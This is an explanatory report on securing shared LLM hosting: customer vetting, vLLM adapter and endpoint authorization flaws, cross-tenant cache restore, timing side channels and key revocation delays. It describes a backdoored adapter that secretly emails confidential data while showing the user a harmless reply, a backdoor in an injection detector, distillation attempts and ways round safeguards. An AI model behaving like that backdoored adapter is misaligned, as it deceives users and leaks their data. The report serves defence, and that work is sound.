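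Anthropic widened access to Mythos in stages. A preview went to about 150 organisations from April, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). In June, Mythos 5 went first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers, and a security team can apply for the one its work requires. Approved teams get Mythos and face less blocking on cybersecurity work. Anthropic's generally available models block most such work, because finding a flaw takes the same skills whether the aim is to repair it or attack it.

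The argument for approving customers is strongest where a request's text cannot reveal its purpose. Anthropic describes an account with a random email address that a reseller was using to relay requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude Opus 5 for about an hour to write a grant application for research at a state-associated laboratory on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The research sought medical knowledge that could also help someone make a virus more dangerous, and Anthropic's filters let the work through. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted, and adds that other developers have taken similar steps.

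Anthropic has seen no attempts to extract outputs from Mythos 5 or the preview, although seven Chinese laboratories targeted its public models. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since few customers had access to Mythos and Anthropic relied on its own monitoring. Zhipu gave up on extracting Fable's cybersecurity skills and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, because its staff judged those models' content safeguards weaker.

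### Stolen standing, hidden users and false matches

A thief who copies a verified customer's key is treated as that customer. In one case, criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI keys during several break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Checking the identity of the key's owner would not have exposed the thieves, because the owner was genuine.

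A customer's key becomes more valuable once the customer is approved to use a restricted model. Anthropic's September findings on criminal and state hacking reported no malicious activity on Mythos, but one of the xAI keys that leaked in 2025 gave access to unreleased versions of Grok. An approved customer therefore has more reason than most to bind its credentials to a machine and to keep the approved work in a separate account. If approval covers a whole organisation, even a minor application's key may give access to a model with fewer safeguards.

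Verification can also confirm the wrong party. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company with no visible connection to it. A shell company can be properly registered and pay its bills, so it might pass a check that did not trace its owner. Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their own customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers, so the people writing the prompts never dealt with Anthropic. SenseTime needed no account because it bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Hou and colleagues examined Aurora, a popular project that uses ChatGPT's free website anonymously. Because no account is required, the host has no customer to verify.

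These checks reduce customers' privacy. To verify identities, a host or its contractor has to handle official documents, and a break-in could expose any that it keeps. The Fireworks AI intruders took billing details, which customers can replace more easily than a passport or a name.

Some legitimate users cannot get access. Anthropic does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so an honest developer in China cannot qualify by providing documents and may turn to a reseller. Anthropic invites organisations to apply for access to Mythos, which could exclude a security researcher who works alone.

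False matches cut off honest customers. Two companies may share an office network, a payment agent or a privacy service, and a host that treats this as proof of common control will group them together. Suppose a host has a million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to pools, and its matching system catches 95% of the pooled accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It flags 9,500 pooled accounts and 9,900 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged accounts are honest. If 7.4% of the accounts were abusive, the rate Stripe suspected among sign-ups, the honest share would fall to about 12%.

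Asking flagged customers to prove their identity does less damage than banning them immediately. In this invented example, if nine in ten of the 9,900 honest customers flagged passed the check, only 990 would lose access. Anthropic's February disclosure gives no figure for honest customers flagged by mistake, so outsiders cannot tell how its error rate compares with the example.

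## Whether a key's limits hold inside the model server

Narrow keys, short-lived credentials, gateways and customer checks apply before a request reaches the machine that runs the model. There, one program handles requests from many tenants at once. If it lets one tenant use a second tenant's adapter, reopen their conversation or detect their prompts, the earlier checks do not protect the second tenant.

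### Two tenants, one base model, three adapters

Suppose a host runs one base model for the retailer and a medical clinic. The retailer owns two adapters, retail-chat for its customer-service assistant and retail-returns for a program that handles refunds. The clinic owns clinic-notes, which it tuned on its patient records. The host has issued three keys.

| Key | retail-chat | retail-returns | clinic-notes |
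|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's assistant | yes | no | no |
| Retailer's refund program | no | yes | no |
| Clinic | no | no | yes |

The host serves the models with vLLM, an open-source program. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, a caller chooses an adapter by putting its name in the field that normally names the model. The operator gives each adapter a name and a file location when starting the server, but doesn't assign it an owner. If the retailer's assistant sends the name "clinic-notes", vLLM applies the clinic's adapter and answers as usual.

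The host therefore has to check in a table like the one above that the key is allowed to use the requested adapter before it passes the request on. Checking only that the key is valid and that the adapter exists would let through the retailer's request for clinic-notes. Keeping adapter names secret is also difficult, because vLLM's list of models shows every adapter on the server and the location of its files. A gateway should build each tenant's list from its own table instead of forwarding vLLM's.

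The gateway must also ensure that vLLM reads the same model name the gateway checked. A caller could send a request with two model fields, one containing "retail-chat" and the other "clinic-notes". If the gateway read the first and vLLM read the second, the request would pass the check and run the clinic's adapter. The gateway can prevent this by writing the approved name into a new request.

A caller who can reach vLLM's address directly bypasses the table, so the host needs a network rule that lets only the gateway connect to the model server.

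### What vLLM's own key covers

vLLM's developers warn operators against relying on vLLM's own API key instead of a network rule. The key protects only endpoints whose path starts with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere, according to vLLM's *Security*. Other endpoints on the same server accept requests from anyone who can reach them.

| Endpoint | Needs the key | What a caller can do there |
|---|---|---|
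| /v1/chat/completions | yes | run the model |
| /v1/load_lora_adapter | yes | load an adapter, if the operator has enabled this |
| /invocations | no | run the model |
| /pause | no | stop the server from generating text |
| /abort_requests | no | discard requests in progress |
| /update_weights | no | change the model's weights |

The /invocations endpoint exists for compatibility with SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, and calls the same inference functions as the protected endpoints, so a caller with no key could probably request clinic-notes through it and get an answer. vLLM also has an optional second interface, on a separate port, with no authentication. Its developers recommend placing a web server in front of vLLM that forwards requests only to approved endpoints.

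Attackers could also get past the key on the protected endpoints. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, covers versions from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0 and rates the flaw's severity 9.1 out of 10. The router, the part of the server that delivers a request to an endpoint, used the request's real path, but the key check used a web address rebuilt partly from the Host header, a line in which the caller names the server. If the Host header ended in "/health?", the rebuilt address appeared to lead to the health check, which needs no key, while the router delivered the request to the chat endpoint. According to CIRCL's *GHSA-94f4-hr76-p5j6* (2026), servers behind a standards-compliant web server such as nginx were not affected.

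Even callers who go through the gateway may be able to reach internal systems through vLLM. vLLM can download images and other media from an address in the request, and it does so from inside the host's network. Unless the operator restricts the allowed domains, a tenant could point it at an internal service, including the metadata server that gives programs their cloud identity.

### Loading and replacing adapters

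By default, vLLM loads adapters only when it starts, but an operator can set an environment variable to allow loading while the server runs. The loading endpoint's path starts with /v1, so the server-wide key that permits chat requests then also permits loading and unloading adapters. If the host gave that key to the retailer, the retailer could unload clinic-notes.

The retailer could also replace the clinic's adapter, because a load request can include an option that swaps an adapter's weights and keeps its name. The clinic's requests would still name clinic-notes and pass the gateway's check, but they would run on the retailer's weights. A table of keys and adapter names therefore controls only which names a key can use, and the host has to control separately which weights are loaded under each name.

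vLLM can also load an adapter in response to an ordinary request. With an optional plugin, it looks for any unfamiliar name in a local folder or in chosen repositories on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. If a host blocks the loading endpoint but uses such a plugin, a chat request can still trigger a load. Checking the name against the table first prevents this, because the gateway refuses names that it doesn't list.

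vLLM's developers say that operators should use runtime loading in production only in an isolated, fully trusted environment. Some hosting tools depend on it anyway. AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading* lists the setting as a prerequisite for managing adapters on AIBrix, a platform for serving models across many machines. A host that uses it has to keep the loading endpoints away from tenants and reserve them for administrators.

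### An adapter that steals data

Someone who can load an adapter can give a model harmful behaviour that is hard to notice. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) described such an attack in June, and the software company Red Hat reproduced it in September. Red Hat's adapter was a 35-megabyte file for a small Qwen model, and training took about six minutes on one consumer graphics card. Of the 270 training examples, 130 taught the model to email confidential drug research to an outside address and then answer the user normally. The other 140 taught it ordinary behaviour, including sending legitimate emails. The trigger was the topic rather than a fixed phrase, so a scanner that searches for suspicious words would miss it.

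Red Hat compared the model with and without the adapter on four prompts. The adapted model handled an ordinary email and a public question correctly. On both prompts containing confidential data, it sent the data to the outside address while showing the user a harmless reply. The unmodified model leaked nothing. The data was fictional, and the email tool only wrote to a local file. Four prompts are enough to show that the attack is possible, but too few to measure how reliably it works. The attack also depended on the assistant having an email tool.

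Red Hat describes an attacker loading the adapter, using it and unloading it in three requests, leaving no file behind. As described, this would not harm other tenants, because vLLM applies an adapter only to requests that name it. The attacker could steal data only from their own prompts. The threat to the clinic comes from the replacement option, which would let an attacker put malicious weights under the name clinic-notes. Red Hat also writes that any client able to send requests to the server could load an adapter, but that is true only if the operator has enabled runtime loading and either no key is set or the client has it.

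Red Hat recommends loading only approved adapters, at startup, and identifying each by a fingerprint of its file so that nobody can change the contents unnoticed. It also recommends a network rule that allows connections only from the gateway. These measures protect the clinic from an intruder, but they don't help a tenant that chooses a poisoned adapter from a public site, because the key, name and fingerprint are all correct.

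Normal accuracy tests may not reveal the problem either. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) poisoned a small fraction of the training examples for a model that detects prompt injection. The backdoor worked reliably, and the model kept its accuracy on ordinary inputs. But a backdoor trained on a single reference to an RFC, a numbered internet standard, responded to any RFC reference. This should help testers, who would not have to guess the attacker's exact trigger.

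### Saved conversations that another client could open

A server can save the intermediate results of a conversation so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at the next turn. llama-server, part of the open-source llama.cpp project, can write these results to disk and restore them later if the operator turns the feature on. MinIO's *llama.cpp + MemKV* promotes a storage product built on this feature for uses that include multi-tenant services.

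Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested whether llama-server keeps different clients' saved conversations separate. They used two clients, each with its own valid API key. The first saved a conversation containing a random secret, and the second asked the server to restore it. The server did so in all 200 trials, 50 with each of four models. It checked that the second client's key was valid, then restored whichever conversation the request identified without checking who had saved it.

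Ibrahim and colleagues then had the model continue the restored conversation, and it revealed the secret in 126 of the 200 trials (63%). The Gemma and Qwen models repeated the secret every time, Nemotron in 25 of 50 trials and Phi-4 in only one. A low figure doesn't mean the conversation was safe, because the second client had already restored it, and a different question might have led the model to reveal the secret.

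The attack works only if the saving feature is on and the attacker has a valid key and the identifier of the victim's conversation. The researchers ran it only on their own servers, with one version of the software. They counted 1,221 llama.cpp servers open to the internet on 4 July 2026 but did not test whether any were vulnerable.

A gateway can block the save and restore operations, or record which tenant saved each conversation and refuse requests for it from others. llama-server could make the same check itself if it stored an owner with each conversation. If the gateway uses one key for all its tenants, it would also have to tell the server which tenant sent each request, because their requests would otherwise all appear to come from a single client.

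Prompts can also stay in the server's memory after it has answered them. Ibrahim and colleagues had twelve tenants use one server in turn, then found 110 copies of text from eleven of them in its memory. A patch that erased some of this data left 78 copies, still from eleven tenants. An ordinary API client cannot read this memory, but a program running under the same user account on the machine might be able to. Erasing the cache of intermediate results changed average response times by less than 0.6%. Finding every copy is harder, because the software duplicates the prompt several times while preparing it for the model.

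### Prompts that leak through response times

If a server lets tenants reuse each other's intermediate results, a request that matches the start of someone else's recent prompt gets its first token sooner. An attacker with an ordinary key can guess at another tenant's prompt and check each guess by timing the response.

Suppose a law firm and an attacker both use the plain base model, and the firm's prompts begin with a standard phrase followed by a client's name. The attacker sends the phrase with each likely first token of the name, and the fastest response shows which one is right. The attacker then repeats this for each later token. If the name is five tokens long and each token has 500 plausible values, this takes at most 2,500 different guesses, whereas guessing the whole name at once could take 500⁵, or about 3 × 10¹³. Each guess needs only one token of output, so a small budget may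 not stop the attack.

Private adapters offer some protection here. The intermediate results depend on the weights that produced them, so a correctly written server reuses them only between requests for the same base model and adapter. If the gateway stops the retailer from calling clinic-notes, the retailer cannot use that adapter to test guesses about the clinic's prompts. Tenants who share a base model without adapters do not have this protection.

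*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) showed that attackers could use these caches to infer other users' prompts. Gu, at Stanford University, then tested 17 commercial model APIs in September and October 2024. Eight cached prompts, and seven of those shared the cache between organisations. Providers may have changed their systems in the two years since.

The timing signal is strong when the matching text is long enough. Researchers measure it with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cached request is faster than a randomly chosen uncached one. An AUC of 0.5 means that timing does not distinguish the two, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* reports tests on vLLM in which the AUC was 0.571 for a one-token match and 0.99 for eight tokens. The advisory overstates the first result when it says an attacker could distinguish the two reasonably well,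 since 0.571 is little better than chance.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured an AUC of 1.000 for all four of their models, even over an internet connection with an average round trip of 78 milliseconds. Cached requests returned their first token after 20 to 318 milliseconds on average, depending on the model, and uncached ones after 786 to 2,998. In simulations, random network delays with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds did not hide the difference. When the standard deviation was 500 milliseconds, the AUC for three of the models fell to between 0.85 and 0.93. These tests ran on consumer-grade hardware, and faster data-centre machines would probably show a smaller timing gap.

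In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran three published attacks against models of different sizes. EarlyBird identified one token from 467 candidates in 92.4% of attempts on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but only 6.2% on a small Qwen model, which processes prompts so quickly that reuse saves little time. InputSnatch searched 250,000 combinations of name and condition and recovered both in up to 59.4% of cases, though never on the small model. OptiLeak sent guesses in batches and used the order in which the answers came back. It found 67.6% to 81.8% of sensitive tokens within 10,000 guesses.

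Yan and Zhang also compared several defences.

| Defence | Attack success | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each tenant, or a salt | 0–1.0% | median wait for the first token 44–46% longer on the DeepSeek model |
| SafeKV, which isolates only prompts it classifies as sensitive | up to 2.0% | almost none on public text |
| Mirage, which delays responses to suspected probes | 0–0.4% | up to 1.5% on public text |

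A salt is a value the server mixes into the fingerprint of cached text, so that only requests with the same salt can share results. vLLM accepts a salt with each request but does not require one. If callers choose their own salts, a tenant that omits one stays exposed, and an attacker who learns a tenant's salt can probe that tenant's prompts. The gateway should therefore set a long random salt for each tenant and overwrite any the caller sends.

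Separate caches reduce performance more when tenants have more text in common. Yan and Zhang measured the loss with 500 simulated users sending public prompts, a setting in which sharing helps. The retailer's assistant repeats the retailer's own instructions, which a private cache can still reuse, so separation would probably reduce its performance much less. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) argues that complete separation slows ordinary users down even where attackers could not exploit the timing. It proposes a system built on vLLM that keeps common prompt openings available to everyone and isolates tenants selectively.

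A salt separates cached text but leaves a gap for images, audio and video, because vLLM also keeps processed media in other caches. A caller can attach an identifier to a media file so that vLLM doesn't have to compute a fingerprint of it. If two tenants use the same identifier for different files, vLLM may use the first tenant's file to answer both. Its developers recommend that gateways make these identifiers distinct for each tenant.

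Mirage keeps the shared cache but hides its effect on response times. The gateway counts the new continuations that follow a sensitive opening and, by default, allows one at normal speed. After that, it delays the first token of every response under that opening to roughly the time of a slow uncached one, and delays the rest of the answer by the same amount. In one test, a legitimate first request took about 150 milliseconds to return its first token, but 418 milliseconds during an attack.

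Yan and Zhang prove a minimum for the number of guesses an attacker needs. If the secret holds *H* bits of uncertainty, the gateway lets *N* guesses through without delay, and each delayed response leaks at most *δ* bits, an attacker who wants near-certain success needs at least about

*N* + (*H* − *N*)/*δ*

guesses. Take a secret with a million equally likely values, or about 20 bits, and one undelayed guess. Mirage's default settings put *δ* at about 0.03 if its estimates of response times are perfect, so the minimum is about 630 guesses. Without a defence, it would be 20 if each guess revealed one bit. An automated attacker can easily send 630 requests, so this guarantee is modest. The measured success rates are better evidence for the defence.

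The system also has to know which openings are sensitive, since it never delays text classed as public. An attacker could exploit the delay by probing an opening so that its real users lose the benefit of the cache.

### What a gateway can enforce alone

A gateway can enforce a key's budget without help from the server only if it accounts for every field that affects the cost. vLLM's *n* parameter sets how many separate answers the server generates for one prompt, up to 16,384 by default. The retailer's request limits each answer to 1,000 tokens and costs at most $0.021 for one answer. With *n* at its maximum, the request could produce 16.4 million output tokens and cost about $246, but a gateway that ignored *n* would still reserve only $0.021. vLLM's developers suggest a maximum of 64 or 128 for public services, and a gateway can refuse higher values or include them in its estimate.

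| Limit | Can a gateway enforce it alone? | Change needed in the server |
|---|---|---|
| Which adapter a key may call | yes, if callers cannot reach the server directly | none |
| Who may load or replace an adapter | yes, by blocking the loading endpoints | none |
| How much a key may spend | yes, if it counts every answer requested | none |
| Who may restore a saved conversation | yes, by blocking the operation or tracking owners | a stored owner, for the server to check by itself |
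| What response times reveal | partly, with delays | separate caches or support for salts |
| How long prompts stay in memory | no | erasing every copy |
| How an approved adapter behaves | no | none; someone has to test the adapter |

vLLM's developers say that salts reduce particular risks but don't isolate tenants from each other. For tenants that need isolation, they recommend either a separate copy of vLLM for each or a gateway that authenticates callers and controls the salts and media identifiers. Separate copies remove the shared cache, but they are expensive. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes 140 gigabytes, so the retailer and the clinic would need 280 gigabytes of memory for two copies. A clinic with patient records may decide that a private copy is worth the price, while a retailer answering questions about its catalogue probably would not.

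## How long a cancelled key keeps working

An owner who discovers that someone has stolen a key will usually cancel it straight away, but the host may still accept it for a while. The revocation window is the time between the cancellation and the last request the host accepts with that key. Researchers have measured windows from about four seconds to nearly 23 minutes.

A cancelled key can keep working for a time because a large host checks keys on many servers, often on several continents, and the cancellation has to reach each one.

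### Four ways a server can learn that a key is dead

Suppose the retailer's host keeps a central database of valid keys and checks requests on 20 servers. The simplest method is for each server to look up the key in the database on every request, so a deletion takes effect at the next request. The lookup takes a millisecond or two inside one building but perhaps a tenth of a second from another continent. The host also has to refuse every request while the database is down, even if its models are running. If the database works 99.9% of the time, that is almost nine hours a year. Copies of the database closer to the servers reduce both problems, but each copy lags behind the original, so a cancelled key can keep working until the copy is updated.

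The second method is a cache with an expiry time. Each server remembers the result of a lookup for *T* seconds. If the retailer's key sends a server ten requests a second and *T* is 60, the server needs one lookup for every 600 requests, and it can keep serving known keys through a short database outage. After a deletion, any one server accepts the key for another 30 seconds on average. A thief can try all the servers, though, so the window lasts until the last copy expires. With *S* servers whose copies expire at unrelated times, the expected window is

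*T* × *S*/(*S* + 1),

which is about 57 seconds for 20 servers. The expiry time has to run from the last lookup. If it restarts whenever someone uses the key, a thief who keeps sending requests can keep the key alive indefinitely.

With pushed invalidation, the host sends every server a message to delete the cancelled key from its cache. The message normally arrives within about a second and doesn't slow down requests. A server that is restarting or cut off from the network will miss it, so the host also needs an expiry time for cached keys or a way for servers to retrieve missed messages.

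A gateway can detect cancelled keys by checking for changes at regular intervals. Portkey's *Cache Behavior* describes a gateway that caches each key for seven days and checks with the central system every minute for changed items. It deletes its copies of those items and fetches the new versions when a request next needs them, so a cancelled key normally stops working within about a minute. If the gateway loses contact with the central system, a cancelled key could presumably keep working until its cached copy expires, up to seven days after the last fetch. A key with a preset expiry date still stops working on time, because the gateway already has the date.

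The fourth method uses self-contained signed credentials, such as the short-lived ones that programs get in exchange for an identity document. A server checks the signature and expiry time without consulting a database. Since there is no database entry to delete, the host cancels a credential by adding it to a deny list that each server keeps in memory. The list stays short because the host can drop an entry once the credential expires. A host that cancels 1,000 one-hour credentials an hour never has more than about 1,000 entries. It has to deliver each new entry to every server, and a server that misses one will accept the credential until it expires.

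| Method | Revocation window | Cost to each request | If the central database fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup on every request | almost none | one lookup, slow over long distances | the host refuses everyone |
| Cache with an expiry time | up to the expiry time | a lookup only when the copy expires | known keys work until their copies expire |
| Pushed invalidation | usually seconds, longer if a server misses the message | none | known keys work, possibly including cancelled ones |
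| Signed credential with a deny list | usually seconds, at most the credential's remaining life | a signature check and a search in memory | existing credentials work until they expire |

### Answers already being generated

All four methods check the key when a request arrives, so cancelling it does not by itself stop an answer the model has already started. At 50 tokens a second, an 8,000-token answer takes 160 seconds. If a thief had 100 requests like the earlier coding example running when the owner cancelled the key, those requests could still cost up to $42 in total.

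To stop requests that are still running when a key is cancelled, the host has to record which key started each request and tell the model server to drop that key's requests, which vLLM's /abort_requests endpoint can do. If the key was stolen, the host also has to remove any batch jobs the thief left in a queue. During a routine replacement, an owner would rather let running answers finish, so a host ideally offers both kinds of cancellation.

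A gateway has to stop a cancelled key's requests individually, because many tenants' answers may travel through the same connection software. *httpx cache eviction incident* (Crabbe, Jaffer and Dholakia, 2026) describes a LiteLLM update, meant to clear expired cache entries, that closed connections the gateway was still using for model calls. The developers took about six days to fix it. The update was unrelated to cancelled keys, but a gateway that closed a shared connection to stop someone using a stolen key could cut off other tenants in the same way.

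### Google's 23 minutes

Of the keys measured, Google's older API keys kept working the longest after deletion. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) reports ten trials that the security company Aikido ran over two days. In each trial, the researchers created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until no request had succeeded for several minutes. The deleted keys worked for a median of about 16 minutes, with a range of nearly 8 to nearly 23. A spot check a few weeks later gave no sign that a temporary network fault had caused the result.

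The share of requests accepted did not fall steadily after the key was deleted. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79% of requests in one trial and 5% in another. Even 5% is enough for a thief who keeps trying. If each request has an independent 5% chance of success, 60 requests give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds, and sending them takes 15 seconds at four requests a second.

The share of requests accepted also varied by location. Aikido ran five more trials from rented Google machines in the eastern United States, western Europe and south-east Asia, sending requests from all three at once. In the first minute of the first trial, Google accepted 82% of the requests from the United States, 60% of those from Europe and 32% of those from Asia. Over the whole window, the median acceptance rate was about 49% for the American and European machines and 22% for the Asian one. Leon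 can't explain the pattern from outside Google, partly because a machine in Singapore does not necessarily send its requests to Google's servers there.

The researchers kept their request rate low to avoid burdening Google, and Leon says a higher rate might reveal a longer window. Ten trials also cannot establish a maximum, so a deleted key could keep working for longer than 23 minutes, the longest window anyone has reported.

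Keys for Google's Maps and BigQuery services behaved the same way, so the delay comes from the type of key, not Gemini. The newer Gemini keys stopped working after about one minute, and service account keys after about five seconds. Leon argues from this that Google could cancel the older keys faster, even at its scale. The inference is fair, but the three types of key may depend on different systems that Google could not easily merge.

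Google made the problem worse by telling owners in its web console that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests". The console offered no way to speed up the deletion or confirm that it had finished.

Google first closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". Leon understood Google's position to be that the delay was a known property of the system, not a security problem. *Threat hunters find Google API keys still usable 23 minutes after deletion* (Johnson, 2026) covered the findings on 21 May, and the next day Google reopened the report as a P0 bug, its most urgent class. Some coverage, including Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*, predates the reopening and still says Google won't fix the delay.

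Leon's post mentions the reopening but no completed fix. Gemini customers have benefited mainly from Google's move to the newer keys, which should stop working about a minute after they are cancelled. The switch does not shorten the delay for an older key that opens Maps or BigQuery.

Evidence about OpenAI is much more limited. In a post on the company's developer forum, *Why is it possible that I can still use a key*, one user reported that a deleted key occasionally still returned normal answers. The user suspected that a cache was the cause but gave no timings.

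### Four seconds at AWS

AWS is much faster, but an intruder can do more damage during its short delay if the stolen credential has broad rights. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* explains that changes to users and permissions take time to reach all of its data centres, and advises developers to confirm that a change has spread before relying on it. Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency* puts the delay at about four seconds. An intruder can see the change in the account's settings immediately, while AWS still enforces the old permissions.

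Suppose an administrator discovers that an intruder controls a user called bob and attaches a rule denying bob everything. The rule doesn't take effect for four seconds. The intruder's script checks bob's permissions every second, so it finds the rule and deletes it using bob's existing rights before the rule is enforced.

Agavriloae reported the problem to AWS, which fixed part of it by preventing deleted access keys from creating new ones. Agavriloae also wrote notyet, a program that lets companies test their response to such an intruder. When the program detects that its access key has been cancelled, it creates a temporary role (a set of permissions that a user can take on) with full administrator rights, switches to it, and uses it to create a new user with a new access key. Only creating the role and switching to it have to happen within the four seconds, because the later steps use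 the role's own credentials.

Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* describes tests in which someone playing the defender tried to stop the program. Deactivating its key, deleting its role, editing its permissions and running AWS's own containment scripts all failed. Scripts that disabled each new key as it appeared were sometimes fast enough to stop the program, but might not work against a different one.

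The reliable method was a service control policy, AWS's term for a rule applied from above the account, which an intruder inside the account cannot remove. These policies work only for accounts in an organisation, and they don't restrict the organisation's management account. Sonrai Security sells a product based on these policies and helped improve notyet before its release, but its conclusion matches Agavriloae's, and anyone can repeat the test because notyet is public. Sonrai Security describes the technique as one defenders should expect, not one criminals already use.

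Other clouds have similar delays. Kabinet's *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers* describes small tests by one researcher. A Google service account could re-enable itself within about five seconds of being disabled. On Alibaba Cloud, a user kept access for about six seconds after the researcher attached a rule denying all access. A disabled Microsoft administrator kept access for about 14 seconds and used it to re-enable the account. Microsoft still cancelled the old login, and new logins failed for a while before access returned. Microsoft tells customers in its documentation to expect delays of up to 15 minutes.

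A key that permits only inference cannot create users or roles, so four extra seconds give a thief nothing except four seconds of tokens.

### What the window costs

If the reseller in Google's LLMjacking report ran up its bill of nearly $1 million in eight hours, the rate was

$1,000,000 ÷ 28,800 seconds ≈ $35 a second.

That is probably near the top of the range, because the bill and the eight hours may come from separate cases. If they come from the same case, each of the 500,000 calls cost almost $2, nearly five times the maximum cost of the earlier coding request. A safer figure is the $100,000 in a single day that Muncaster reports for some victims, or about $1.16 a second.

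| Credential | Window | Cost at $35 a second | Cost at $100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS access key | 4 seconds | $140 | $5 |
| Google service account key | 5 seconds | $170 | $6 |
| Newer Gemini key | 1 minute | $2,100 | $70 |
| Older Google key, median | 16 minutes | $33,000 | $1,100 |
| Older Google key, longest | 23 minutes | $48,000 | $1,600 |

These figures assume that the thief sends enough extra requests to make up for the refused ones. Without those extra requests, the thief would spend about $24,000 in 23 minutes at the higher rate if about half the requests were accepted.

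At $35 a second, a strict $50 budget cap would stop the spending in under two seconds, before even AWS had finished cancelling the key. The host has to check the cap against a current total, because if the total were one minute old, the thief could spend another $2,100. This matters when one cap has to cover several gateways. Portkey's gateways, for example, report their usage to the central system once a minute.

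A very high spending cap does little to limit the loss. According to the security company Bitdefender, Google's higher Gemini billing tiers have caps of $20,000 to $100,000 or more. At $35 a second, a thief would take almost ten minutes to reach the lowest cap and would not reach $100,000 within the 23-minute window. Johnson points out that Google also moves customers to higher tiers automatically.

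The time before anyone cancels a key usually matters more than how long the key keeps working afterwards. In the eight-hour case, another 23 minutes would have added less than 5% to the bill. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a search for leaked credentials of every kind in 224 million public code repositories, collected by August 2025. When the company tested the credentials in July 2026, 543,699 still worked, and half of those had been public for more than 784 days.

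In *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, Honea (2026) proposes an open standard under which every leaked credential would be "dead, or dying" within 60 seconds of its discovery. This would remove most of the delay that Truffle Security found. But "dying" would include an older Google key that still worked for another 23 minutes, so the standard would protect owners better if it set a deadline for the last accepted request.

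### What to do first after a theft

These measurements imply an order for containing a theft, which depends on the credential's rights and on whether the thief is already using it.

1. **Block an identity with broad rights from above.** If the stolen AWS credential can change users or permissions, the company should apply a service control policy before touching the key. Deleting the key first warns the intruder and leaves about four seconds to create a new identity. If the credential permits only inference, the owner can go straight to deletion.

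2. **Delete the key before replacing it, if the thief is spending.** According to Google Cloud's *Manage API keys*, the "Rotate key" command creates a second key and leaves the first one working until the owner deletes it. At $35 a second, each minute spent updating applications first would cost $2,100. Deleting first interrupts those applications, so an owner who sees no misuse may prefer to install the replacement before deleting the old key. The same choice arises with service accounts. EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026) notes that disabling the whole account can stop access immediately but also stops every program that uses it.

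3. **Stop running answers and queued jobs.** A company that runs its own gateway or model server can do this itself, while a customer of a shared host has to rely on the controls the host provides.

4. **Treat the key as live until the window has passed.** Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes for an older Google key and watching for successful requests under that key's name. Refused requests are less useful, because Google's console groups those from all deleted keys under a single "UNKNOWN" label.

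5. **Look for credentials that the thief created.** The intruders in the case from Datadog Security Labs also tried to give some of their new users passwords for the web console. A search made before the window closes can miss a user created in its last seconds, so the company should search again afterwards. It should also remove the thief's right to manage keys, because Google lets anyone with that right restore a deleted key for 30 days.

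## What scheduled rotation prevents

A revocation window begins only when someone cancels the key, and owners who don't know about a theft have no reason to cancel it. Rotation means replacing a credential and cancelling the old one. Doing this on a schedule can cut off a thief's access even if nobody has noticed the theft. Critics argue that thieves use stolen keys too quickly for any schedule to matter, and that owners should instead replace a key when they have evidence of theft.

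### Replacement by the calendar or on evidence

*Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft revision of SP 800-57 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that in general "short cryptoperiods enhance security". A cryptoperiod is the time for which a key is authorised. The 2020 revision remains the current standard, according to Encryption Consulting. A limited lifetime gives attackers less time to reach a key and reduces the damage if they succeed. For keys that prove identity, the draft suggests a limit of one or two years, mainly because an intruder is more likely to reach a key in two years than in one. NIST wrote these limits for cryptographic keys, so they are only a rough guide for API keys.

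Compliance rules are much stricter. A widely used security checklist for AWS accounts, reproduced in the security company Tenable's *2.12 Ensure access keys are rotated every 90 days or less*, requires access keys to be rotated at least every 90 days because rotation "reduces the window of opportunity for a compromised or exposed key". Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* also suggests rotating keys regularly, such as every 90 days.

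By contrast, Clutch Security, a company that specialises in machine credentials, argues that rotating them every 30, 90 or 120 days creates "a false sense of security" (company announcement, *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds*, Journal of Cyber Policy). It deliberately leaked credentials on cloud platforms, developer forums and software-building systems, and attackers exploited some of them in under a minute.

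NIST's own password rules state that services "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically" but must force a change if there is evidence of compromise. This is compatible with rotating keys on a schedule, because people who have to change a memorised password often make a small, guessable alteration to the old one, whereas a host generates each new API key at random. NIST does share one of the critics' worries about keys. Its draft warns that more frequent changes "might actually increase the risk of key exposure" where people distribute keys by hand and make mistakes.

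### Replacing a key without an outage

If the retailer wants to replace the key that its customer-service assistant uses on two servers, the usual procedure is to keep both the old and new keys working for a while.

1. Create a second key with the same limits and leave the first one active.
2. Install the second key on both servers and confirm that the assistant works with it.
3. Check when a program last used the first key. AWS reports this for its access keys.
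4. Disable the first key without deleting it. AWS recommends this order because the owner can quickly re-enable the key if something breaks.
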